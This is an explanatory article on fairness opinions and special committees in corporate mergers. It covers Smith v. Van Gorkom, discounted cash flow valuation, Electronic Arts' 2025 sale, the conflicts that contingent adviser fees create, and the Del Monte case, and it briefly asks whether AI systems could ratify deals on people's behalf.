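# Fairness Opinions and Independent Special Committees: Approving Complex Deals on Others' Behalf, and Whether AI Could Do It

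## What it means to let someone else approve a deal

A fairness opinion is a letter in which a financial adviser, usually an investment bank, states that the price in a deal is fair "from a financial point of view". A special committee is a group of directors with no personal interest in a deal. The board gives them its power to negotiate, approve or refuse it. Companies use one or both when they merge, sell themselves or do business with their dominant shareholder. In both cases, someone vouches for the terms on behalf of people who will be affected by them but mostly have not studied them.

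The principal is the person or group whose interests are at stake. The ratifier is the person, firm or (conceivably) AI system that approves or refuses a negotiated deal on the principal's behalf. When a public company sells itself, the shareholders are the principal and the board of directors is the most important ratifier. Much of the American law on how boards should make this decision comes from Delaware, because so many companies incorporate there. *Fairness Opinions* (Davidoff, 2006) put the share at more than half of publicly traded US companies.

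### From first offer to closing

*How Deals Die* (Lin and Ricks, 2026) divides the sale of a public company into negotiation, signing, a waiting period called pendency, closing, and whatever follows. Managers usually negotiate the deal alongside bankers and lawyers, and the chief executive may have sought out the buyer, but managers cannot bind the company on their own authority. Delaware's merger statute, like most American ones, requires the board to approve the merger agreement. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, a law-school teaching text, this requirement puts the board in control of the process. At the meeting where the board votes on the deal, the financial adviser typically gives the fairness opinion aloud and sends the letter afterward.

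After the parties sign, a majority of the target's shareholders must still approve the sale. To get that approval, the company drafts a proxy statement (the document in which it describes the deal and asks for votes), files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission and calls a meeting. The parties must also notify antitrust agencies, which usually have thirty days to review the deal. The buyer pays only at closing. Lin and Ricks cite an average time to close of 106 days for midsized deals and 279 days for large ones.

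If somebody sues over a deal, a Delaware judge ordinarily starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. A challenger who cannot rebut the presumption loses, whatever the judge thinks of the price.

Shareholders can reject a deal, but they rarely do. In 2007 Cablevision's shareholders voted down a $10.6 billion offer from the Dolan family, and Lear's voted down a $2.4 billion offer from the investor Carl Icahn, although no one else would pay more in either case. Lin and Ricks collected 5,058 merger agreements signed between 1996 and 2020 and found that 9% to 12% failed to close on the original terms, depending on market conditions. Those figures cover every cause, including rival bids and regulators, so outright rejection by shareholders accounts for only some of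 the failures.

### Why shareholders rely on others

Shareholders find it hard to judge an offer partly because they can't see managers' internal forecasts and have to rely on the share price. Shaffer's *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* lists reasons why comparing an offer with that price can mislead, even when the offer is well above it. Markets sometimes misprice companies, and managers may time a deal or shape the news around it. Takeover rumours may already have lifted the price. The price before a deal also leaves out any extra value the company has to this particular buyer.

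Studying a deal is also not worth a small shareholder's time. Suppose a shareholder with 500 shares suspects that harder bargaining would bring $2 more per share, or $1,000 in total for her. To find out, she would have to read a proxy statement and a merger agreement (the average length of these agreements has more than doubled in thirty years) and then build or buy a valuation. She gains from this work only if her vote changes the outcome. If the chance of that is one in ten thousand, her expected gain is ten cents. Small shareholders therefore sensibly skip the work, even though together they may have tens of millions of dollars at stake. Large investors are more likely to change the outcome. In 2016, the two biggest shareholders of Apollo Education opposed an offer of $9.50 a share, and the buyers raised it to $10.

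So shareholders rely on managers and directors, who may have their own reasons to want the deal. Davidoff notes that executives often gain from a sale in ways other shareholders do not, through severance payments, share options that vest early, or consulting contracts with the buyer.

The conflict is sharper with a controlling shareholder, an owner with enough votes or influence to direct the company. *Conflict Transactions and the Evolution of the Fairness Opinion Landscape* (Hoelscher, 2025) notes that an owner of less than 50% can qualify. Such an owner may enter a related-party transaction, a deal between a company and someone with influence over it. Suppose the owner holds 40% of the shares and sells the company a building for $10 million too much. He bears $4 million of the overpayment through his shares, so he gains $6 million at the minority shareholders' expense. He may also have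 chosen the directors who approve the purchase. Delaware judges therefore review many deals of this kind more strictly.

### *Smith v. Van Gorkom*

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the best-known American case on careless approval, involved no controlling shareholder and no allegation of self-dealing. Justice Horsey set out the facts in his 1985 majority opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court.

Trans Union leased railcars. It had plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use its tax credits, and by the late summer of 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was considering a sale. He was approaching mandatory retirement at 65 and held 75,000 shares. His chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had roughly calculated that a buyer could very easily finance $50 a share from the company's own cash flow, but that $60 would be very difficult. Van Gorkom settled on $55. He had the controller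 work out whether a buyer could repay the debt within five years, then took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, although nobody had estimated what Trans Union was worth.

Pritzker accepted the price and demanded an answer by Sunday evening, 21 September. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for Saturday without telling most of the directors why. He spoke for twenty minutes and did not mention that he had proposed the $55 price himself. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. Romans told the board that he considered $55 fair but at the low end of his range, and no director asked him why. They approved the sale after about two hours. Neither Van Gorkom nor any other director had read the agreement when he signed it that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

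Senior managers revolted, and in October the board approved amendments, not yet in writing, that were supposed to let Trans Union look for better offers. Pritzker's side then drafted them in a way that made a better offer harder to accept. In December the buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts offered $60 a share, subject to financing, but withdrew the offer within hours. Van Gorkom never told the board about it. In February 1981 holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for the Pritzker deal, 7.25% voted against, and 22.85% did not vote.

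The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent and so had lost the protection of the business judgment rule. The directors cited the premium, since $55 was about 45% above the market price of $38, but this proved little because they themselves believed that the market undervalued Trans Union. They also cited their experience, and the board did include several chief executives and a former business school dean, but that experience did not help them because they had not asked the questions. The shareholders' vote could not cure the failure because the company had never told shareholders that the board lacked a valuation. The directors also could not have stayed neutral and left the choice to the shareholders, because the merger statute required them to recommend the agreement or rescind it.

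Horsey added that the law did not require a fairness opinion, and that insiders are often better placed than outsiders to gather the relevant information. Boards bought the opinions anyway. Davidoff traces this to another Delaware provision, section 141(e), which protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers or outside experts. The Trans Union directors had invoked it and failed, because nothing they had received qualified as a report. A letter from a bank would give directors such a report, from someone other than the managers who stood to gain.

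The common account that the case created the modern fairness opinion is somewhat oversimplified. *Fairness Opinions* (Bebchuk and Kahan, 1989) cites a 1981 article for the point that such opinions were already commonplace in mergers. Davidoff reports that targets obtained opinions in 57% of deals over 1980–1985 and 55% over 1986–1989, so the average did not rise between the two periods, although the share varied widely within them and was only 19% in 1985 and 42% in 1986. A clearer increase appears later, in a different sample covering 1994–2003, in which about 80% of targets had an opinion.

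The legal risk of approving a deal without a fairness opinion changed faster than the use of opinions did. Davidoff found only thirteen Delaware decisions before *Van Gorkom* that mentioned a fairness opinion. Shaffer describes the opinions as "effectively mandatory" for target directors since that case. Boards kept getting them even though Delaware's legislature soon let companies waive directors' liability in damages for carelessness. According to Open Casebook, a court would be unlikely to impose liability on the same facts today. Bebchuk and Kahan thought that directors sought the opinions partly to persuade shareholders but, more importantly, to satisfy their own legal duties. A board that wants an opinion for legal protection may care little whether it is informative.

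### Negotiating, certifying, approving

The Trans Union directors treated three distinct jobs as one. A negotiator tries to get better terms from the other side. A certifier gives an expert opinion on the terms as they stand. An approver decides whether the principal should be bound by them.

An investment bank that writes a fairness opinion certifies only that the price falls within a fair range. The bankers address the letter to the board and disclaim any advice to shareholders on how to vote. They don't say what the company is worth. A better deal may have been available, and the bank has no power to stop a bad one. An approver can stop a deal, and has to consider what the bankers leave out, such as whether this is the time to sell, who else might buy, and what happens if the company turns the offer down.

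At Trans Union, Romans had calculated whether a buyer could finance the purchase. The board took his answer as confirmation that the $55 price was fair, and treated that as a reason to approve the deal. Nobody had bargained over the price, valued the company or weighed the alternatives, although someone appeared to be responsible for each of these jobs.

One body can properly do two of the jobs, and a special committee usually both negotiates a deal and approves it. The drawback is that people who have spent months on a deal tend to want it to go through.

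### What a principal can learn from an approval

A shareholder can use Bayes' rule to work out how much more confident to be that a deal is fair once a ratifier has approved it. The calculation uses the share of proposed deals that are fair, the rate at which the ratifier approves fair deals, and the rate at which it approves unfair ones.

$$P(\text{fair}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{fair})\,P(\text{fair})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{fair})\,P(\text{fair})+P(\text{approved}\mid\text{unfair})\,P(\text{unfair})}$$

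Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of proposed deals are fair. A lenient ratifier approves 98% of the fair deals and 90% of the unfair ones. A strict ratifier approves 95% and 30%. Out of 1,000 proposals:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals among 700 fair deals | 686 | 665 |
| Approvals among 300 unfair deals | 270 | 90 |
| Chance that an approved deal is fair | 72% | 88% |
| Chance that a refused deal is unfair | 68% | 86% |

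The shareholder began 70% confident that the deal was fair. The lenient ratifier's approval raises that to about 72%, which hardly justifies a fee. The strict ratifier's approval raises it to about 88%, but she blocks 35 fair deals while the lenient one blocks 14. The increase depends on the ratio of a ratifier's approval rate for fair deals to her approval rate for unfair ones, which is about 1.1 for the lenient ratifier and 3.2 for the strict one. A ratifier who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so her approval leaves the shareholder at 70%.

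The Trans Union board's approval was close to worthless in this sense, even if $55 was a fair price, which the Supreme Court sent back to the lower court to decide. The directors approved the deal in two hours with nothing to read, so they would probably have approved a much worse offer too.

A ratifier who approves most deals may still be judging them carefully, because most of them may be fair. The ratifier's reputation for refusing bad deals may be what keeps people from proposing them. To tell such a ratifier from a rubber stamp, an observer needs to know how often the ratifier approves unfair deals. That is hard to measure when, as Bebchuk and Kahan argued, experts can defend several different meanings of a fair price.

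Deals bargained by AI systems pose the same problem. An AI negotiating agent, which bargains on a principal's behalf, may exchange offers faster than any person can follow, and two such agents may settle on a contract too long or too intricate for the people it binds. Like the shareholder with 500 shares, those people have a stake in the terms, but checking them takes more effort than it seems to be worth, so they accept the contract unread or rely on a ratifier. A person who clicks "approve" on every contract within seconds is at best a lenient ratifier. A hired professional or a second AI system would do better only if it approved fair deals much more often than unfair ones.

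## How a fairness opinion is made and what it certifies

How often a bank would approve an unfair price depends on how it decides what is fair. The sale of the video-game publisher Electronic Arts (EA) shows most of the steps. In September 2025, EA agreed to sell itself to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the investment firms Silver Lake and Affinity Partners for $210 a share in cash. Sidley (2025), Affinity's law firm, described this as a 25% premium over $168.32, the last share price before news of the deal could affect it. Goldman Sachs advised EA on the sale and also gave the fairness opinion. The deal has since closed, according to Silver Lake.

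### Engagement and forecasts

The company hires the bank through an engagement letter, which sets out the bank's tasks and fee. According to Davidoff, the company usually agrees to indemnify the bank and releases it from liability for anything short of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Bebchuk and Kahan cite cases in which managers chose the definition of fairness for the bank, or asked it not to consider what the company would fetch in a liquidation. A company may also withhold information from its own bank, provided it tells shareholders about the restriction.

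Managers then supply forecasts. EA's managers expected free cash flow (roughly, the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment) of $1.7 billion in the fiscal year ending March 2027 and $2.5 billion a year later, a rise of about 50%, followed by much slower growth. The company's estimated value would have been lower if the forecasts had shown a smaller jump, and higher if they had shown the fast growth lasting.

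Bankers discuss such forecasts with the managers but generally assume that they are right. The law allows this unless the bank has reason to think the information is wrong. Bebchuk and Kahan note that in one 1970s merger, the bank used the managers' valuation of the company's timber instead of making its own. Managers who want a deal have a reason to supply figures that make the price look good, which for a seller's managers means cautious figures.

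Banks sometimes work from several forecasts. Duff & Phelps' *In Defense of Fairness Opinions* (2017), a review of more than 3,000 opinions, found more than one valuation scenario in 43% of filings. One scenario might reflect ambitious internal targets and another the consensus of outside analysts. The bank can then compare the scenarios, although management often writes most of them.

### Discounted cash flow

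Bankers usually use the forecasts to build a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation, which adds up a company's future cash and counts later cash for less. They start with the cash they expect in each year of a forecast period, typically three to ten years. They cover all later years with a single figure, the terminal value, usually calculated by assuming that cash grows at a constant rate forever. They convert both to their value today using a discount rate, the yearly return that investors require for bearing the risk.

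$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{CF_t}{(1+r)^t}+\frac{1}{(1+r)^N}\cdot\frac{CF_N(1+g)}{r-g}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the business, $CF_t$ is the cash flow in year $t$, $N$ is the last forecast year, $r$ is the discount rate and $g$ is the long-run growth rate. To get a value per share, the bankers subtract debt, add the company's cash, and divide by the number of shares.

An invented company has 100 million shares, no debt and no spare cash. Its managers forecast cash flows of $100 million, $105 million, $110 million, $115 million and $120 million over the next five years. At a discount rate of 9%, those cash flows are worth $425 million today. With long-run growth of 2.5%, cash flow in the sixth year is $123 million, so the terminal value at the end of the fifth year is 123 ÷ (0.09 − 0.025), or $1,892 million. That is worth $1,230 million today. The company is therefore worth about $1,654 million,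 or $16.54 a share.

Now a buyer offers $17. Using the same forecasts with slightly different rates gives these values per share:

| Discount rate | 2% growth | 2.5% growth | 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $18.25 | $19.58 | $21.19 |
| 9% | $15.61 | $16.54 | $17.63 |
| 10% | $13.63 | $14.32 | $15.10 |

An analyst who prefers a 10% discount rate and a 2% growth rate will find that the buyer is paying 25% more than the company is worth, while one who prefers 8% and 3% will find that the buyer is paying 20% less. Most of the difference comes from the terminal value, which makes up about three-quarters of the total in the middle case. It is calculated by dividing by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which is eight percentage points for the first analyst and five for the second.

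Differences as large as those in the table are ordinary. Electronic Arts' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025) discloses that Goldman used similarly wide ranges, with discount rates from 7.5% to 9.5% and growth rates from 2% to 3%. Goldman estimated the discount rates with the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula that ties the required return to how strongly a share moves with the market. For the growth rates, it relied on "professional judgment and experience", taking into account EA's forecasts and expectations for inflation and the economy. Applying Goldman's rates to EA's forecast cash flow for fiscal 2031 gives a terminal value of about $39 billion at one extreme and $66 billion at the other, and discounting these values to the present widens the gap in percentage terms.

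### Comparisons with other companies and deals

Bankers also look at what investors pay for similar businesses. In a comparable-companies analysis, they divide the share prices of similar listed firms by earnings, sales or another measure, then apply the resulting multiples to the company they are valuing. If the invented company earns $1.10 a share and its peers trade at 13 to 18 times earnings, its shares should be worth $14.30 to $19.80. The range depends on which peers the bankers choose. If they drop the firm at 18 as too different, and the next highest trades at 15, the top of the range falls to $16.50 and the $17 offer looks generous.

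A similar method uses past takeovers, either the multiples that buyers paid or the premiums over the earlier share price. Goldman examined 179 cash acquisitions since July 2015, each worth at least $5 billion. The median premium was 32%, and the middle half of the deals had premiums between 20% and 51%. Goldman also compared each offer with the target's highest share price in the previous year. In another analysis, it estimated what EA's shares would be worth in each of three fiscal years and discounted those values to the present.

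| Goldman's analysis | Range per share | At $210 | At $168.32 (no premium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future share values, discounted | $157–236 | Inside | Inside |
| Premiums over the last unaffected price | $203–255 | Inside | Below |
| Premiums over the 52-week high | $163–218 | Inside | Inside |

The $210 price fell inside all three ranges, though near the bottom of the second. An offer at the existing share price, with no premium, would still have fallen inside two of them. Goldman might not have approved such an offer, since bankers use judgment to weigh the ranges together, but a price that few boards would consider can still look acceptable by most of a bank's measures.

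### Committee, boardroom and letter

Before a bank issues its opinion, some of its other bankers may review the work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, regulates this review through its rule *5150. Fairness Opinions*. A bank must have written procedures that state when it will use an internal fairness committee, how it will choose the members, and how it will decide whether its valuation methods are appropriate. FINRA does not prescribe the methods, and it lets each bank decide which deals need a committee. A committee must include people from outside the deal team, but FINRA's *SEC Approves New NASD Rule 2290 Regarding Fairness Opinions* (2007), the notice that introduced the rule, explains that members of the deal team may also serve on it.

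Bebchuk and Kahan, writing well before the rule, doubted that such committees could do much. Shearson Lehman Hutton, a large investment bank at the time, had a committee that monitored every opinion but had no written guidelines or fixed standards. They argued that a committee can catch careless work and restrain a banker who has grown too close to a client, but that its members work for the bank and can be expected to apply whatever standards serve the bank's business.

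The bankers then present their analysis to the board, usually with a "board book" that sets out the calculations. Davidoff considers this book, not the letter, the useful part. A careful director can use it to ask why the discount rate is 9% or why a certain competitor is missing from the peer group. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that directors must become reasonably familiar with an adviser's report before they rely on it. Delaware courts have since tended to require less, sometimes letting boards rely on an opinion with little or no questioning.

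The letter that follows is two or three pages long, mostly qualifications, with a one-sentence conclusion. When AT&T agreed to merge with SBC Communications in 2005, Credit Suisse First Boston wrote that the exchange ratio was "fair, from a financial point of view, to the holders of Company Common Stock". The bankers did not define "fair", and they almost never do. In the 1980s and early 1990s, some letters called a deal "fair and equitable" or briefly explained the term, but banks stopped because each extra statement gave plaintiffs more to challenge.

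Banks also use the letter to set out what they have not done or decided:

- **The best price.** According to FINRA, banks generally do not address whether the company could have got more.
- **The forecasts.** Credit Suisse First Boston told AT&T's board that it had "not assumed any responsibility for independent verification" of the information it used. A bank that has checked nothing can satisfy FINRA's disclosure rule with one blanket sentence.
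- **The vote.** The AT&T letter "does not constitute a recommendation to any stockholder". In *LAIXY SC13E3*, a 2022 filing for a going-private deal (a purchase of all the publicly held shares, after which the company is no longer listed), Houlihan Lokey's disclaimer extended to the special committee that had received the opinion.
- **Later events.** Houlihan Lokey also accepted no obligation to update or withdraw its opinion. A price that was fair at signing may be a poor one by the time the deal closes. Some boards ask for a fresh opinion before the vote, but Delaware law does not require one unless the board learns that the old one no longer holds.
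- **Other terms.** The bank usually leaves out whether the company will be solvent after the deal. It must disclose whether it considered what executives will receive compared with shareholders, but it need not consider the matter.

Davidoff explains that banks address the opinion letter to the board to make it harder for shareholders to claim they relied on it. He doubts how well this works, because the company has to publish the opinion when it asks shareholders to vote.

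Shareholders receive the letter and a summary of the analysis in the proxy statement. In 1989, according to Bebchuk and Kahan, companies generally left out the calculations. They now disclose much more, partly because of lawsuits. Electronic Arts issued its proxy statement on 20 November 2025. Within two weeks, shareholders had filed three suits, and others had sent demand letters, alleging that the statement left out important information. The company denied this but, to avoid delaying the deal, published more details on 15 December, including forecast taxes and working capital and how Goldman had chosen its growth rates. Shareholders could then test some of Goldman's assumptions, but they still had to take the forecasts on trust.

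### What counts as a fair price

An analyst who knew a company's future exactly would still have to decide what "fair" means. Bebchuk and Kahan describe several definitions a bank could reasonably use for a takeover. A fair price could be what the company is worth if it stays independent, since shareholders keep that value if they refuse the offer. It could be what the highest bidder would pay in an auction. Or it could be the price a buyer and seller would reach by bargaining at arm's length, which would give shareholders part of any gain that only this buyer can create.

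The invented company is worth about $16.54 a share on its own. Suppose savings from combining the two businesses would make each share worth $6 more to the buyer, and a rival would pay up to $20. Splitting the gain equally would give a price of $19.54, and in an auction the buyer would have to pay at least $20. The $17 offer is fair if a fair price has to be at least the company's value on its own, but unfair if it has to be at least the equal-split price or the auction price. A bank that writes only "fair from a financial point of view" does not disclose which definition it used.

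Bankers also apply different standards in different situations. In a friendly merger, "fair" means that a reasonable board could accept the price. In a hostile takeover, where the buyer bypasses the directors and appeals directly to shareholders, "inadequate" means that the company could get a better price. A bank could truthfully call the same $17 offer fair if the directors wanted to sell and inadequate if they did not.

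Analysts who agree on a definition can still reach different values. Bebchuk and Kahan imagine two analysts valuing a company with steady profits of $100,000 a year. One uses a discount rate of 8% and gets $1.25 million, while the other uses 10% and gets $1 million. If the first also expects profits to grow by 4% a year and the second expects 2%, their values become $2.5 million and $1.25 million. They would then disagree about whether an offer of $2 million was fair, and neither would have made a mistake by the standards of the profession.

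Valuations in court cases show similar gaps. In a case over the oil company Shell, valuers using different definitions reached $53, $80–85 and $91 a share. In another case, experts valued United States Sugar at anywhere from $52 to $122, and the judge noted that those at both extremes had impressive credentials. These examples probably overstate how far neutral valuers would differ, because each side in a lawsuit looks for an expert who favours it. Errors can also offset one another, as when an analyst is too optimistic about one product and too pessimistic about another. Bebchuk and Kahan accept this but point out that an optimist tends to be optimistic about everything, and that a bank with a reason to want a certain answer will favour that answer at each step.

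They do not conclude that the opinions are worthless, since some prices lie outside any reasonable range and a bank that approved them too often would lose credibility with courts. But they argue that a bank has a lot of discretion within that range, and they wanted courts to give more weight to opinions that reveal how much. Suppose reasonable values run from $50 to $90 and the offer is $55. A bank can call the offer fair without publishing a range. If it had to publish one, it might choose $50 to $70, and readers would see that $55 was near the bottom. To place $55 in the middle, it would have to publish something like $45 to $65 and defend the assumptions behind $45.

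### How wide the ranges are

Banks' published ranges show how much room they leave themselves. Duff & Phelps (now Kroll) collected opinions filed between January 2006 and September 2016 and expressed each range as a percentage of the offer price. The DCF ranges averaged 78% to 106% of the offer in deals worth $10 billion or more, and 65% to 105% in deals under $100 million. The firm concluded that the ranges are narrow enough to be useful and that most lie within 15 percentage points of their midpoint. It also found that 91% of opinions used more than one valuation method, which it considers a safeguard against unrealistic forecasts because a DCF result far from the others would prompt a closer look.

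Kroll sells fairness opinions and describes itself as the world's leading provider by number, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The figures come from public filings, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but they also support a less favourable reading. In a $10 billion deal with the average range, the buyer could have cut its offer by up to 22%, or $2.2 billion, and the price would still have been within the range if the bank had kept the same valuation. In the smallest deals, the buyer could have cut its offer by 35%.

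The average range for large deals, applied to EA's $210 price, would run from about $164 to $223. EA's shares were trading at $168.32 before the news, so a bank that used a range like this as its only test would have approved an offer with no premium. It would have refused mainly offers below the market price, and shareholders hardly need a bank to warn them about those because they can sell their shares for more on the exchange.

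This calculation uses an average, but the typical width ranged from 23 to 41 percentage points among the most active advisers. Banks also consult several methods, and might well refuse an offer at the bottom of every range. Adding methods makes the test stricter if the price must fall inside every range, but easier to pass if it only has to fall inside a few.

A narrower range is not necessarily more accurate. In the invented example, a bank that tested only 2.5% growth would report $14.32 to $19.58 instead of $13.63 to $21.19, even though it knew nothing more about the company.

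The filings also don't show how often banks refuse. If a bank tells directors privately that it can't support a price, they may negotiate a higher one or drop the deal, and the refusal and the lower price may not appear in Duff & Phelps' sample. The bankers whose opinions do appear already knew the offer when they chose their assumptions. The average range contains the offer price, as one would expect either if most offers were fair or if bankers built their ranges around the offers.

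Fairness opinions may be more useful where shareholders have no good market price to consult, as with a small, thinly traded company or a building that a controlling shareholder wants to sell to the company. Davidoff argues that an opinion is redundant when a company has held a proper auction, but that a rigorous valuation can help when no such process is available. However, Duff & Phelps found the widest valuation ranges in the smallest deals, which it attributes to shorter histories and less predictable cash flows. The bank therefore has the most room to call a price fair in some of the deals where shareholders have little other evidence of value.

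## How fees and client relationships pull on the adviser

A bank's freedom to call a wide range of prices fair matters more because the bank usually has a stake in the answer. Companies often hire the same bank both to advise on the deal and to write the opinion. Sweeney (1999) explained in *Who Says It's a Fair Deal?* that the fee for the opinion is usually due whatever happens, while the advisory fee is much larger and almost always contingent, meaning that the company owes it only if the deal closes.

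Berger, Geoffroy and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?*, describe a bank that earned $1 million for its opinion and stood to earn about $43 million for its advice if the deal went through. If refusing to give the opinion had killed the deal, the bank would have lost the $43 million. Davidoff described contracts that go further, under which the bank earns its opinion fee only if it finds the deal fair.

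Bankers who cannot support a price seldom say so in writing. According to Sweeney, they turn down the assignment or quietly resign, because a negative opinion earns them too little to make up for the business they would lose by giving it. A board that does receive a negative opinion can hire another firm. The directors of Foamex International rejected an opinion that the price was too low and hired another firm, which gave them a favourable one.

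### What a contingent fee rewards

Companies have good reasons to make advisers' fees contingent on a sale. Selling a company can take months of finding buyers and getting them to bid against each other, and a flat fee pays the same for a half-hearted search as for a thorough one. A contingent fee also spares the company a large bill if no sale results. If the fee is a percentage of the price, the bankers earn more when they get a higher price.

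That percentage gives the bankers much less reason than shareholders have to hold out for a higher price. The invented company in the valuation example was worth $16.54 a share on its own, and a buyer offered $17. If the company's bankers asked for $18, the buyer might walk away. Shareholders would gain $1 a share if the buyer agreed and lose 46 cents if it left, so on average they benefit from asking as long as the risk of losing the buyer is below 68%. The bankers would add about 6% to their fee if the buyer agreed and lose all of it if the buyer left, so they benefit only if the risk is below about 6%. At a risk of 30%, the bankers do better by recommending the $17 offer, although asking for $18 would be better for shareholders.

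In general, if the company is worth $V$ a share on its own, the offer is $P$ and the bankers could ask for $d$ more, the highest risk worth taking is

$$\text{for shareholders: }\frac{d}{P+d-V}\qquad\qquad\text{for the bankers: }\frac{d}{P+d}$$

The formulas match when $V$ is zero. Bankers on a percentage therefore bargain as if the company would be worthless without the deal. For a company close to failure, that is nearly right. If the invented company were worth only $2 a share on its own, shareholders should accept a risk of up to 6.3%, and the bankers would accept 5.6%. The fee works worst when the offer is close to what shareholders already have, which is also when they most need to know whether the price is fair. (The calculation ignores the bankers' reputation, which may make them bolder.)

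The case for contingent fees also rests on what a company wants from its negotiators, which is effort and a higher price. A certifier doesn't negotiate the price, so a fee that depends on closing gives her only a reason to approve. Companies could pay one bank a contingent fee to negotiate and another a flat fee to certify, but the second bank costs extra and starts with less knowledge of the deal. Sweeney also reports that a purchase was stopped after Prudential Securities, while preparing an opinion for the buyer, found that someone else owned the patents its client expected to acquire. The story comes from a Prudential banker, but it suggests that a bank that stands to lose if a deal fails can still do the work properly.

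### Loans, other clients and repeat business

A flat fee would not remove the bank's other interests. The bank may want to earn fees by lending the buyer money for the purchase. It may also have worked for the buyer before and hope to do so again. A buyout firm regularly buys and sells companies, so it can offer a bank work year after year, whereas a company that sells itself outright needs a bank for that kind of deal only once.

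The target's managers matter too, since they often choose the bank and may keep their jobs under the new owner. Bankers also have personal reasons to please clients. Charles Elson, a law professor whom Sweeney interviewed, said that a banker's bonus usually depends on the firm's profits. Berger and colleagues add that a bank may own shares in the buyer, and so could profit from a deal that underpays the target's shareholders. They also note that advisers who helped build a deal are likely to believe it is fair, even if they have no money at stake.

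### Why a biased adviser can credibly say little

Shareholders who know about these interests can discount what the bank tells them, but they cannot recover everything the bank knows. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser with a known bias can credibly communicate. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses Crawford and Sobel's model to test language models and sets out its simplest version.

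The adviser sees a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, which can stand for how good a deal is. He can send the shareholder any message without penalty, and she cannot check it. She then chooses an action $a$, also a number, which can stand for how strongly she supports the deal. She wants $a$ to equal $\omega$, and he wants it to equal $\omega+b$, where $b$ is his bias. Each loses the square of the distance between $a$ and the action they wanted.

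A biased adviser can't be relied on to report exact numbers truthfully to the person he advises. Suppose his bias is 0.1, meaning he wants her estimate to be 0.1 above the truth, and she believes any number he gives her. When the truth is 0.5, he reports 0.6. If she learns to subtract 0.1, he reports 0.7, and he keeps raising the number as she corrects for more.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose he reports only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". She responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 would like her to choose 0.4. Since 0.15 and 0.65 are both 0.25 away from that, he is indifferent between the two messages. He prefers her response to "low" if he sees anything below 0.3 and her response to "high" if he sees anything above it, so he has no reason to lie.

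With more than two messages, each range has to be $4b$ wider than the one below it to keep the adviser honest at every boundary. If there are $N$ ranges and their widths add up to 1, the narrowest has a width of

$$\frac{1-2N(N-1)b}{N}$$

This must be positive, so the largest possible number of distinct messages is the largest whole number $N$ for which $2N(N-1)b$ is below 1.

| Bias | Messages | Boundaries between them |
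|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | None |

At a bias of 0.25, $2N(N-1)b$ equals 1 for two messages, but it must be below 1. That leaves only one message, which carries no information, so she chooses 0.5 whatever he tells her. At smaller biases, the ranges are narrowest at the bottom because an adviser who leans towards approval is more believable when he gives bad news. At a bias of 0.1, two messages cut her average loss by about 63% compared with hearing nothing.

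A letter that contains only the word "fair" only loosely resembles one of these coarse messages. Fear of lawsuits is a simpler explanation for the vague wording. Fairness opinions also come with calculations that readers can partly check, and a bank that lies may lose a lawsuit or its reputation, whereas the model has no penalty for lying.

In one respect, the model understates the bank's bias. The adviser in the model wants a deal to get slightly more support than it deserves, so he still wants a bad deal to get less support than a good one. A bank that cares only about its contingent fee wants the deal to close whether it is good or bad. If shareholders can only vote yes or no, and the bank's message affects the bank only through that vote, the bank would always send whichever message produces a yes, and shareholders would learn nothing from it. The word "fair" is informative only to the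 extent that something else, such as fear for its reputation, would make the bank refuse to call a bad price fair.

### Del Monte and Rural/Metro

Fear of exposure did not restrain Barclays when it advised Del Monte Foods on its sale to a group led by Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR). According to *Court of Chancery Enjoins Shareholder Vote and Enforcement of Deal Protection Provisions* (2011), a summary of the case, Barclays charged $2.5 million for the fairness opinion and would earn another $21 million if the sale closed. It also expected $21 million to $24 million for lending to KKR. At least $42 million, about seventeen times the fee for the opinion, therefore depended on completing the sale to the KKR group.

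In February 2011 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, found on a preliminary record that Barclays had hidden two things from Del Monte's board. Cleary Gottlieb's *Lessons of Del Monte Foods for Companies Running or Considering a Sale* recounts that Barclays got KKR to agree that the bank could provide part of the loan. The next day Barclays asked Del Monte for permission to lend, without mentioning that agreement. It also concealed for over a month that another buyout firm, Vestar, had joined KKR's bid. Vestar had been the highest bidder in an earlier round, so the partnership removed an obvious rival to KKR.

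The board then let Barclays run the "go-shop", a period after signing in which a seller looks for better offers. If Barclays had found one, it could have lost the fees for lending to KKR. Because of the loan, the board had paid another bank, Perella Weinberg, for a second fairness opinion. The second opinion gave the board a separate view of the price but could not restore the competition that might have raised it.

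Laster wrote in *In re Del Monte Foods Company Shareholders Litigation* (Justia) that Barclays "secretly and selfishly manipulated the sale process". Most of the board's decisions appeared reasonable, and the opinion explains that the deeper problem emerged only when the plaintiffs obtained internal documents and testimony. Laster postponed the shareholder vote for 20 days and, until the vote, barred the buyers from enforcing contract terms that discouraged rival bids. The shareholders later settled their claims for $89.4 million. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Del Monte Settlement Highlights Risk of Conflicts in Buyout Financing* (2011) called this one of the larger settlements in Delaware shareholder litigation and reported that Del Monte's new owners and Barclays would jointly fund it.

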